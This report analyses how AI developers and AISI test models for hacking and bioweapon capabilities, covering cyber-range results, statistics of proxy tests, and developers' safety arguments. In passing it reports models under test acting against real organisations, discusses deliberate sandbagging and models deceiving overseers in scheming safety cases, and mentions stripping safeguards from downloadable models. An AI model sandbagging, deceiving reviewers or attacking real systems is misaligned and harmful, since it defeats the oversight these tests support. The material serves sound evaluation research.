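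GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were hard to interpret until the newer Astra models succeeded. A model that fails a puzzle with a planted solution has missed something, but nobody had planted a solution in this network, so it might have been secure against any model, however dangerous. The Astra models showed that there was a way in and that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed it. GPT-5.6 Sol may still be able to break into companies with less secure networks.

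### What the range lacked

Zero Energy's most important omission was a live defender. Its protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, so a good security team would have had plenty of time to notice something and shut the model out.

AISI had also turned off some of Windows' protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow, because a criminal who controls a network still has to steal something or do some damage, and may need to stay hidden for weeks.

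A setup error made the test easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the ones that face the outside world. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". Real companies make setup errors too, so the result is still useful, but it is better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one. AISI plans to isolate the networks better in the next version and to test models starting from both outside and inside.

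Other differences from a real network may have made the test harder. Zero Energy was small and tidy, with no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. AISI also thinks the models might have done better with improved software around them, a larger budget or a person directing them. It didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might need help with only the most difficult part.

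Zero Energy's security is therefore hard to compare with an ordinary company's. It is probably easier to break into than a bank with a security team working day and night, and harder than a small firm that hasn't updated its computers for a year.

### Why the agencies took it seriously

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said in its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He didn't claim that AI could now reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the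 simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The simulation had no security team, which shouldn't much reassure a company that doesn't have one either.

To solve Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this in its earlier ranges. A model that can investigate an unfamiliar system is more likely to succeed on other networks than one that relies on recognising a well-known weakness, because other networks may not have that weakness.

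In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports rapid progress since April. It regards the results as a minimum because it suspects that the models can do more than it got them to do. It also says the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an attacker using the public versions would have to get round those first. That protection may not last long, because people can remove the safeguards from models they download. Help Net Security reports that AISI estimates that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the leading ones, and that Haigh therefore expects some to have similar hacking abilities during 2027.

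### Why hacking tests can come so close to the real thing

Biology testers have to leave out much of what makes an attack difficult, because if they kept adding the missing parts, they would eventually be making a weapon.

A cyber range is built from the same kinds of computers and software as its target. The computers in Zero Energy run Windows, as most companies' computers do, and a model attacks them with the same commands it would use on a real company. The test is safe because AISI has cut the network off from the outside world and nobody depends on it. AISI could add a security team, cloud services or a thousand more computers without making the test more dangerous, as long as the network stayed isolated. Hacking testers can therefore make a proxy almost as difficult as the threat task, which biology testers can't safely do.

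Hacking tests can also use a real system if its owner agrees. In 2026, AISI's engineers asked several models to look for weaknesses in AISI's own research platform. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. AISI says that finding it cost less than £150 and that a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI's ranges test similar skills, so this is some evidence that success on a range carries over to real systems. In biology, nobody could give permission for a comparable test, because an outbreak would spread beyond the people who had agreed to it.

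The resemblance also makes the tests dangerous if isolation fails. In several cases in 2026, including one at AISI, models under test took action against real organisations.

The hacking test and the laboratory trial also differ in cost and speed. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price, although AISI also paid for five months of building the test. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. A hacking test can give a clear answer within days of a new model's arrival, while biology testers were still interpreting their trial of mid-2025 models a year after those models came out.

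The same conditions make it easier for models to get good at hacking. A model gets the same quick feedback on a failed command as on a faulty program, so it can try thousands of approaches. It also acts on its own ideas, rather than relying on a novice who might misunderstand them or carry them out badly.

These advantages explain why testers ran out of harder tests for hacking first. They went from short puzzles to a protected company network in little over two years, and models kept up. Passing a virology exam still leaves open the large question of whether anybody could use the model's advice. For a model that passes Zero Energy, it is mainly unclear whether it could get in from outside and whether a security team would stop it.

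A few harder tests remain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking abilities, gives results from September 2026 on the company's own tests. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, and FrontierCyber tests whether it can find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
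| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of Irregular's 22 small, self-contained challenges at least once, so those are nearly saturated. The elite challenges are still far from saturated. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that Irregular's ratings don't match what models find difficult. Models may therefore solve the elite challenges before they finish the others.

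A hacking attack on a power station or factory has to affect machinery as well as computers, and the people running the machinery may step in. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an industrial system, but the simulation is only as accurate as its designers' understanding of the real machinery. Nobody will let a model attack a working power station to check the simulation, so for these targets hacking testers face much the same problem as biologists.

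## Why a harder test is less certain to be easier than the threat

The hardest tests look much more like real attacks than the easiest exams do, so a model that passes them is more worrying. But their realism doesn't make failing them more reassuring. The inability argument depends on the test being easier than the attack, which is harder to show when the test is difficult.

### Margin and resemblance

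Someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, even though a warm pool is nothing like the sea. A 30-kilometre swim across a cold lake would be a test much more like the Channel, which is about 33 kilometres wide at its narrowest. But a swimmer who gave up on the lake after 28 kilometres might still cross the Channel on another day, partly because salt water is more buoyant than fresh water.

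The pool swim is much easier than swimming the Channel but doesn't resemble it much, while the lake swim closely resembles it but is only a little easier. A test can also be both much easier and quite realistic, like swimming one kilometre in the Channel itself. Hacking testers can build the equivalent, such as a lifelike company network with weak defences.

Leading models pass tests like that. To argue that its model can't carry out an attack, a developer can use only tests that the model fails, and as models improve, those are increasingly the hardest ones. Harder tests leave less margin between the test and the attack, but they usually resemble the attack somewhat more closely, since the obvious way to make a test harder is to put back parts of the attack that the easier test left out.

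How much resemblance they gain varies a lot. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Test | Resemblance to the threat task | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam | Low | Usually large |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Low, since the model only gives written answers | Doubtful, since most virologists score below leading models |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Moderate | Still large, since the laboratory supplied everything |
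| The Last Ones | Fairly high for a small, weakly defended company | Small for such a company, larger for a well-defended one |
| Zero Energy | High, apart from the missing security team | Doubtful, since many real networks are less secure |

The virology test has the worst trade-off between difficulty and realism of the five tests. It is too hard for most specialists, but it is still a written exam.

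*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) makes a proposal that seems to avoid this problem. It recommends a standard list of precursory capabilities, which it defines as "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform a certain action at all. The list would run from skills that are far from catastrophic risk to skills that are close to it. A task can't be easier than any of its necessary parts, so if a skill really is indispensable, a model that lacks it can't perform the threat task, however basic or advanced the skill is.

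This would work if testers could use a piece of the threat task itself as the test, but in practice they build an imitation of it. The imitation may be harder than the original in some respects, and this becomes more likely the more it contains.

### A simple model of the miss rate

Suppose one could measure each model's skill at the proxy and at the threat task on a single scale. A model just able to do the threat task would, on average, be better at the proxy than it needs to be, by an amount equal to the margin, m. But models are uneven, and some are worse at the proxy than their skill at the threat task would suggest. If these differences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ, then for a model just able to do the threat task:

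miss rate = Φ(−m ÷ σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The spread, σ, is small if the two tasks draw on the same skills and large if they don't.

The last column of the next table shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to each miss rate. As before, the calculation assumes a 20% prior chance that the model can do the threat task. The false-alarm rate is now 10% instead of 20%, because fewer models that can't do the threat task will pass a harder test. All of these inputs are invented.

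| Margin ÷ spread | Miss rate | Chance that the model is able after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 16% | 4.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 12% |

The original easy test missed 1% of capable models, so a model that failed it had a 0.3% chance of being capable. The harder test misses 16%, which raises that chance to 4.3%, about fourteen times as high. A model that passes the harder test has a 68% chance of being capable, compared with 55% for the easy test. The harder test is therefore better for confirming danger but worse for ruling it out, which is what a developer needs to do to release a model without safeguards.

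Even with no margin, a fail still lowers the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 12%, but a developer could hardly build a safety case on a 12% chance.

The miss rate depends on the margin divided by the spread, so moving to a harder test does not raise it as long as the spread shrinks in proportion to the margin. Defenders of harder tests can reasonably argue that a test that resembles the threat task more closely should have a smaller spread. If the margin falls from 3 to 1 and the spread falls from 1 to one-third, the miss rate stays at 0.1%. If the spread falls only to one-half, the miss rate rises to 2.3%.

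Nobody knows whether it does, because the spread is as hard to measure directly as the miss rate. The limited evidence suggests that models are very uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Irregular's hard hacking challenges than on its easy ones, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 got similar results on short biology tasks but very different results on a long one.

The calculation is pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that every model able to do the threat task is only just able to do it. A model whose skill exceeds what the task needs by one σ would fail the same test 2.3% of the time, not 16%. But unless progress comes in large jumps, the first dangerous model, which is the one developers most need to detect, will probably be only just able to do the task.

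*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a more general model that orders tests by the severity of the dangers they can detect. It gives each level of danger a sensitivity, which is the rate at which testers would detect an AI model capable of it. Sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, so in the simple model above it falls from 99.9% to 50% as the margin shrinks to zero. According to the paper, these rates are difficult to estimate because the field is so new.

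Both models also depend on a reasonably clear definition of what counts as dangerous, and biology may not supply one. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that a risky biological capability is unlikely to emerge at a single clear threshold, because someone still has to obtain materials and do the physical work. SecureBio expects a spectrum of uplift. A test could then be comfortably easier than causing one kind of harm but no easier than causing a less ambitious kind.

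### Steps an attacker could skip

A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the task is a true precursor, meaning that no attacker could cause the harm by a route that avoids it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think testers could justify this assumption for misuse by people if they understood the possible routes as well as the attackers do. They don't see how anyone could justify it for a model acting by itself, since the model might use a route no human would think of.

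A large test contains more assumptions of this kind than a small one. Suppose a proxy test has ten steps, and for each step experts are 95% sure that an attacker would need it. If their errors are independent, there is only a 60% chance that all ten are necessary. A model that gets stuck on an unnecessary step fails the whole test. Testers can reduce the problem by recording where the model got stuck and asking whether an attacker could have avoided that step, but they may not think of every way to avoid it.

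A review of a real safety case shows how easily an ability that seems necessary for severe harm can turn out not to be. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. According to the company, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an understanding of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had not required stealth. They found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a bad code release.

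Only one of these examples meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which includes losses above $1 billion. CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, but Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both were accidents, and a model trying to do the same thing on purpose would have to get its change accepted. But it would need to deceive people only once, and a model that failed a demanding test of stealth could still do that.

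In biology, experts dispute whether an attacker needs tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that assume so may create a false sense of security. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case involves chemistry rather than virology, and one success doesn't show how many people would have failed. But if Brent and McKelvey are even partly right, a test that requires a specialist's tacit knowledge may demand more than an attacker would need.

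### Getting less than the model's best

A harder test also makes it easier to underestimate a model through poor elicitation, because small shortfalls compound over a long task. If a model can succeed at each step 98% of the time, but the testers' setup gets only 95% from it, its chance of finishing 50 independent steps falls from 36% to 8%.

Real shortfalls can be much larger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, another paper by Barnett and Thiergart, reports that GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the software weaknesses of one type in a 2024 benchmark. Within months, a project called Naptime put better software around the same model, which then exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. This result would have invalidated any safety argument based on the 5%.

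Balesni and colleagues expect the gap between tests and real use to grow as models take on more complex tasks. They say representative tests are especially hard to build for tasks that take a long time or involve other people or large systems. Elicitation also tends to be stronger when testers spend more on it, so an informative test of a long task becomes expensive. Developers and their critics disagree about how large a computing budget is enough.

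Longer tasks also weaken the main proposed defence against sandbagging, which is to train the model on examples of excellent performance at tasks almost identical to those in the test. A model that learns to do well on these examples should find it very hard to do badly on the test deliberately. Balesni and colleagues say that testers can easily match the examples to the test when it consists of multiple-choice questions answered directly. But when a task takes many steps, the model's earlier choices lead it into situations that the examples may not cover, and nobody knows whether an advanced model could still underperform deliberately in those situations. The examples also have to come from someone at least as good at the task as the model, and there may be few such people for the hardest tests.

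### Too few runs

Multiple-choice exams have hundreds of questions, but testers often run a long task only a few times. If a model fails every time, its true success rate could still be well above zero. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate to be the one that would produce such a run of failures only 5% of the time. For n independent runs without a success:

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

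| Runs, all of them failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A model that fails all ten runs of a test might still succeed a quarter of the time if it were run many more times. If it failed a hundred runs out of a hundred, that figure would fall to 3%, but few testers can afford that many. Anthropic's long protein-design task gave each model a budget of $10,000, so a hundred runs could cost $1 million.

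An attacker may not need a high success rate. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all ten runs of a test. Someone who ran it 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. This matters most in hacking, where an attempt may cost a few hundred dollars and an attacker can move on to another company after each failure. A biological attacker would need weeks and more materials for each attempt.

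Balesni and colleagues mention a partial remedy: breaking the task into smaller steps and estimating the chance of finishing from the chance of completing each one. If a model completes the first half of a task in 20% of runs, and the second half in 10% of runs that start with the first half already done, its chance of finishing is about 2%. Ten full runs would probably have included no successes. But the estimate is wrong if the model leaves its own first half in a worse state than the one the testers supplied.

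Trials with people have the same weakness and cost more to enlarge. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety researchers should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If a trial finds no significant difference, researchers should then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is small enough to fall within limits they set beforehand.

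Whether a trial's result is reassuring depends heavily on the limit chosen. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of a worrying effect. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the interval around the estimate for a typical task ended at 2.62 times, which would exclude a fivefold improvement but not a doubling. A doubling might be tolerable if almost nobody can do the task anyway, but alarming if thousands of people can nearly do it.

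### Less warning

A failed test is also supposed to show that danger is some way off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes early warning as a way to ensure the developer has time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. The warning period runs from when a model passes the proxy to when one can do the threat task, and it gets shorter as the margin shrinks.

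A simple calculation uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. If that length doubles at a steady rate, then:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(length of threat task ÷ length of proxy)

The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the two tasks.

| Length of proxy compared with threat task | Warning if length doubles every eight months | Warning if length doubles every four months |
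|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 24 months | 12 months |
| One-quarter | 16 months | 8 months |
| One-half | 8 months | 4 months |
| Equal | None | None |

Replacing a proxy one-eighth as long as the threat task with one half as long cuts the warning time by two-thirds, from three doublings of task length to one. Faster progress shortens it further. The doubling time for AISI's hacking tasks shortened between 2025 and 2026, so even a developer that kept the same test would have lost much of its warning time.

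If the developer tests models every three months, it may discover a pass almost three months late, which would cut four months' warning to little more than one. Laboratory trials take far too long to run this often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" that the company has reached in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but said the results remained ambiguous.

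Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using existing trials to predict how much a new model would help people from its scores on cheaper benchmarks. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the prediction crossed a set limit. This could save a lot of time, but only if the benchmarks aren't saturated.

The warning-time calculation fits hacking better than biology, where much of the work is done in a laboratory and doesn't get easier just because models can finish longer tasks on a computer. The calculation also assumes steady progress. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can predict the gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability, or even be sure there is one. If a single improvement in training produces both the precursor and the dangerous capability at once, no test will give the developer any warning.

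Google DeepMind's policy assumes that if one model stays below an alert threshold, models built before the next regular test will too. Reviewers of the company's safety case are concerned about this assumption because the company is working to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. It is doing so because these abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, also make a model more useful. The reviewers therefore think a safety case should specify what behaviour would make it invalid.

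### From "easier than" to "much like"

Supporters of realistic tests could answer that a test doesn't need to be easier than the attack if it imitates the attack well enough. If a simulated network is almost the same as a company's network, a model that can't break into the simulation probably can't break into the real one. This argument is sensible, but it differs from the inability argument of 2024 and needs different evidence.

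A developer who claims that a test is easier than the threat task has to show that the threat task requires everything in the test. The test can leave out other parts of the threat task, since they would only make the real task harder. To show that the test is much like the threat task, the developer has to account for every important difference, whether it makes the test easier or harder. Zero Energy, for example, was easier than many companies' networks in some ways and harder in others. A developer making the inability argument could ignore the missing security team, but one arguing from likeness has to weigh it against the other differences.

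Goemans and colleagues accept likeness as one reason to trust a proxy. They suggest supporting the claim with "prediction evals", which check how well people can forecast whether a test result will carry over to untested conditions. Forecasters' record here is not encouraging. The virologists who predicted the laboratory trial's results expected four times as many successes among people without AI as there were.

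Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more systematic method. Researchers would describe each task along several dimensions, calculate how similar any two tasks are, and check whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar safe tasks. Only then would they extend the prediction to the dangerous task. The paper gives an R² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction as an example of strong predictive performance, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the other scores.

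That may be a good start for research, but it is a low standard for ruling out a catastrophe. With an R² of 0.25, the spread of the prediction errors is still √(1 − 0.25), or 87%, of what it would be without the proxy, so knowing the proxy score narrows the uncertainty by only 13%. An R² of 0.9 would narrow it by 68%. Even then, the prediction would be based on safe tasks, and the dangerous task might differ from all of them in whatever makes it dangerous.

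Hacking testers can collect this evidence more easily, because they can compare results on a simulated network with results on real systems whose owners agree. In biology, researchers now study how test results differ from real-world risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of that risk. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, drew on hundreds of papers, including benchmarks, trials with people and developers' safety policies. Ho and Berg noted in 2025 that benchmarks almost always miss many complications of real work, even when their designers try to capture practical laboratory skill.

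In the simple model, a test exactly as difficult as the threat task has no margin, so its miss rate for a model just able to do the task is Φ(0), or 50%, however small the spread is. Even perfect evidence that the test resembles the task wouldn't change this. A close resemblance does give confidence that a model that fails the test isn't much more skilled than the task requires. If the spread is one-quarter of a point, a model whose skill is a full point above the requirement has a miss rate of only about 0.003%.

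So a developer whose model fails a very realistic test can say that the model is either unable to do the threat task or barely able. That may be enough for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, with safeguards and regular retesting. It is much less reassuring for a model that anyone can download, because a small improvement in prompting or software after release could make the model capable of the task.

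### Lower pass marks

Keeping the difficult test but lowering its pass mark can also recover the lost margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative pass marks to guard against weak elicitation, and they also help when a test is too close in difficulty to the threat. In the invented example, lowering the mark by one σ would raise the ratio of margin to spread from 1 to 2 and cut the miss rate from 16% to 2.3%.

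More harmless models would then pass the test. If the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 30%, a model that failed would have a 0.8% chance of being dangerous instead of 4.3%, but a model that passed would have only a 45% chance instead of 68%. That seems a good trade for a developer worried about catastrophe, though it would mean applying safeguards to some models that don't need them.

A lower pass mark might give earlier warning, as results from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step hacking test, illustrate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps, and Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in April. A developer that had set the mark at 16 steps would have had about two months' warning, or more if an earlier model had got that far. Two months isn't long, but a mark at the last step would have given no warning.

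A lower mark only helps if the developer sets it before seeing the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that evaluators should define and agree on thresholds while designing a test, rather than debate them during the evaluation. Otherwise a company with a model ready for release will be tempted to find reasons why a score just above the mark doesn't count. A more basic limitation is that many leading models would already score above any cautious mark, so even an honest test would not let their developers argue that the models lack the dangerous capability.

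### Several failed tests

A developer could also combine several difficult tests that are unconvincing on their own. Suppose a model fails two tests, each with a miss rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the errors are independent, an able model would fail both only 2.6% of the time, and the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.8%. This is as good as lowering the pass mark, and failing a third test would reduce the chance further.

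Errors on similar tests are seldom independent, though, because testers often use the same prompts, software and computing budget. If half of the 16% miss rate comes from a weakness in that shared setup, a capable model affected by it fails every test. A capable model would then fail both tests about 8.7% of the time, and the chance of danger after two fails would be 2.6%, more than three times as high as if the errors were independent. More tests with the same setup could never bring the combined miss rate below 8%, because the weakness would affect them all.

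*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists this weakness among the doubts about a safety case that builds on Google DeepMind's. Two of the safety case's claims about what the model cannot do rest on the same method of testing by proxy, not on independent evaluations. The paper also lists noise in the human scores used for comparison, which was large enough to reverse the result on two of the five tasks.

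Barrett and colleagues suggested that several diverse arguments for one claim might make high confidence easier to reach. The diversity of the tests matters more here than their number. A second laboratory exam adds little to the first if the same program marks both. A hacking test run by an outside institute with its own software, a trial in which skilled people use the model, and a search for signs of misuse after release could all be wrong, but probably for different reasons.

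## What developers argue once a test is passed

A developer whose model has passed a dangerous-capability test can still argue that the model isn't dangerous. The developer can set a harder test of the same threat, or concede that the model poses that threat and argue only that it doesn't pose a worse one. It can also ask experts for their opinion of the model, or compare the model with one it has already released. Developers have made all four arguments about biology since 2025.

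### Claude Opus 4 and the planning trial

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new protections against its use in developing weapons. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company had not shown that the model could help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, but its models had improved so much on the tests that it could no longer confidently rule this out. The new protections included classifiers that monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information.

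Anthropic had also tried harder tests. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to scoring well above them. An exam can't show whether people could use the model's answers, so Anthropic ran several trials in which participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

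People who used Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. In a similar experiment in 2023, plans written with language models were not significantly better than those written with the internet alone.

Anthropic was right not to wait for a score above the 125% threshold that puzzled Ho and Berg, because that threshold may have been impossible to reach.

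These trials only measured planning on paper. Anthropic calls them imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and an attacker's persistence. The obvious next test is a laboratory trial, and Anthropic had tried a small one in 2024. Eight people followed fairly basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, so Claude had little room to help. Active Site's much larger trial in 2025 had the opposite problem, because hardly anyone in either group finished.

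When a model passes a test, the most direct response is to give it a harder test of the same threat, which works if the model clearly fails. Neither laboratory trial gave a result that clear. Anthropic could keep looking for a better test, but it had to decide what to do about the model in the meantime.

OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use other software, could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company defines "High" capability in biology as the ability to give that help, and it treated the product as High as a precaution.

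### Known weapons and new ones

By 2026, Anthropic had split its question about chemical and biological weapons in two. Anthropic gives the definitions in its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July:

- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model has this capability if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe.
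- CB-2 covers new weapons. A model has this capability if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. With its help, a well-resourced team could design a new agent, check that it works and deploy it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

Anthropic treats Opus 5 and several weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities, although it isn't certain that they do. Its protections include classifiers, vetting for customers who want exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic thinks these protections make the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. It says that because they are already in place, it matters less whether the models actually have CB-1 capabilities.

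Conceding CB-1 is more cautious than disputing it, but the case for releasing the model then depends on the safeguards. If people get around the classifiers, the model might still help them make existing weapons, even if the evidence shows it can't help develop new ones.

After this concession, Anthropic could again argue from inability, as long as it had tests for CB-2 that its models failed. Developing a new weapon is much harder than copying a known one, so even a difficult test may be much easier than the real task. If so, failing the test would be strong evidence that a model can't do the real task.

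### RNA sequences and viral shells

Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics on two such tests. Both are harmless and use unpublished data, so models can't have seen the answers in training. Anthropic describes each as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for the capability it is concerned about.

In one test, the model gets RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement, but isn't told what was measured. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score as high as possible.

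Dyno had already given this task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology and asked them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic gave each model two hours of computer time and a million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Each model made eight attempts. The prediction score measures how closely the model's ranking of the sequences matches the true ranking, and the design score is the measured quality of its best new sequence.

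The other test concerns adeno-associated viruses, which don't cause disease and often carry gene therapy into patients' cells. The model is given 1,000 altered versions of the virus's protein shell and estimates the probability that each will still assemble properly. Its score is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a shell that assembles than to one that doesn't, so guessing scores 50%. To pass, a model has to use reasoning to outscore a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised model trained on protein sequences.

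Opus 5 passed two of the three marks above which Anthropic considers a result on these tests notable:

| Test | Mark | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RNA sequences | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants | Passed |
| RNA sequences | Average above the best human participant | No pass reported |
| Viral shells | Above a simple use of ESM-2 | Passed |

In one attempt, Opus 5 beat the best human at predicting the scores of the highest-scoring RNA sequences. Anthropic has set no threshold for this measure, which it added because the original scores had become less useful for telling its latest models apart.

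If these tasks are necessary but insufficient, passing them doesn't show that a model has CB-2 capabilities. But it is doubtful whether the RNA task is necessary. The 57 people came from the job market, so a well-resourced team could hire someone to do this work, whereas CB-2 is about expertise that such a team can't easily hire. A model that did badly with RNA sequences might still fill in for the specialist the team lacked if it could tell the team which ideas were worth pursuing.

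The mark for viral shells may also be too low to stay useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest general-purpose models match or beat specialised models on most of the protein tasks it tried. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets, although specialised models helped supply sequences and select candidates. Models this good would probably also beat a simple use of ESM-2.

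### Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5

Anthropic could no longer say that Opus 5 had failed the CB-2 tests. It argued instead that Opus 5 was less capable than Claude Mythos 5, an existing model that Anthropic did not consider to have CB-2 capabilities.

Most of the automated scores didn't support this, but a longer version of the RNA test gave some support. Anthropic gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5 eight marked reports from an earlier model's attempts, 24 hours of computer time and two million tokens, and asked them to improve on those attempts. Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on every measure except one.

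Mythos 5 completed the 24-hour protein-design project, but Opus 5 did not. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's failures to its working habits. The model tends to build elaborate systems for checking its work and then spend hours repairing them, sometimes before it has any results to check. It also puts too much effort into changes that hardly matter. Anthropic concluded that these habits make Opus 5 a poor substitute for a scarce specialist, whose work is open-ended and hard to verify.

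A developer that has studied one model thoroughly can sensibly skip some expensive tests on a later one if it has good evidence that the later model is weaker. Anthropic held no sessions with experts and ran no trials with people for Opus 5, because it had decided that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. It had seen the checking problem on several tasks, but its one detailed example, the protein-design project, had only three runs.

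Failure caused by a bad habit is also less reassuring than failure caused by a lack of knowledge. A user might notice that the model was stuck and tell it to stop checking, and Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to train the habit out of the next version.

The comparison also mattered for safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same biological protections as the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable, the public version of the Mythos models, has additional biology safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that classifiers on the latest version, Fable 5.2, block most biology research tasks, which Opus 5 then answers instead. Giving these tasks to a model with weaker protections makes sense only if Opus 5 is less dangerous than the model it stands in for, so showing that it is no more dangerous would not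 be enough.

Small differences can also add up over a series of comparisons. Suppose a developer treats a new model as no more dangerous than the previous one if it scores less than three points higher. Ten successive models, each scoring two points higher than the last, would all meet this standard, although the tenth would score 20 points higher than the original model. Comparing every new model with the same well-studied one would avoid this.

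### Asking the experts

In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and gave the public version the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. The company had updated its threshold for new weapons a month earlier, in its *Risk Report* (2026), so verdicts from before and after August may not be strictly comparable.

The case that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the CB-2 threshold relied heavily on experts who had worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical advice inadequate. An outside review of the public evidence reached the same conclusion, but criticised how few people the case depended on. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

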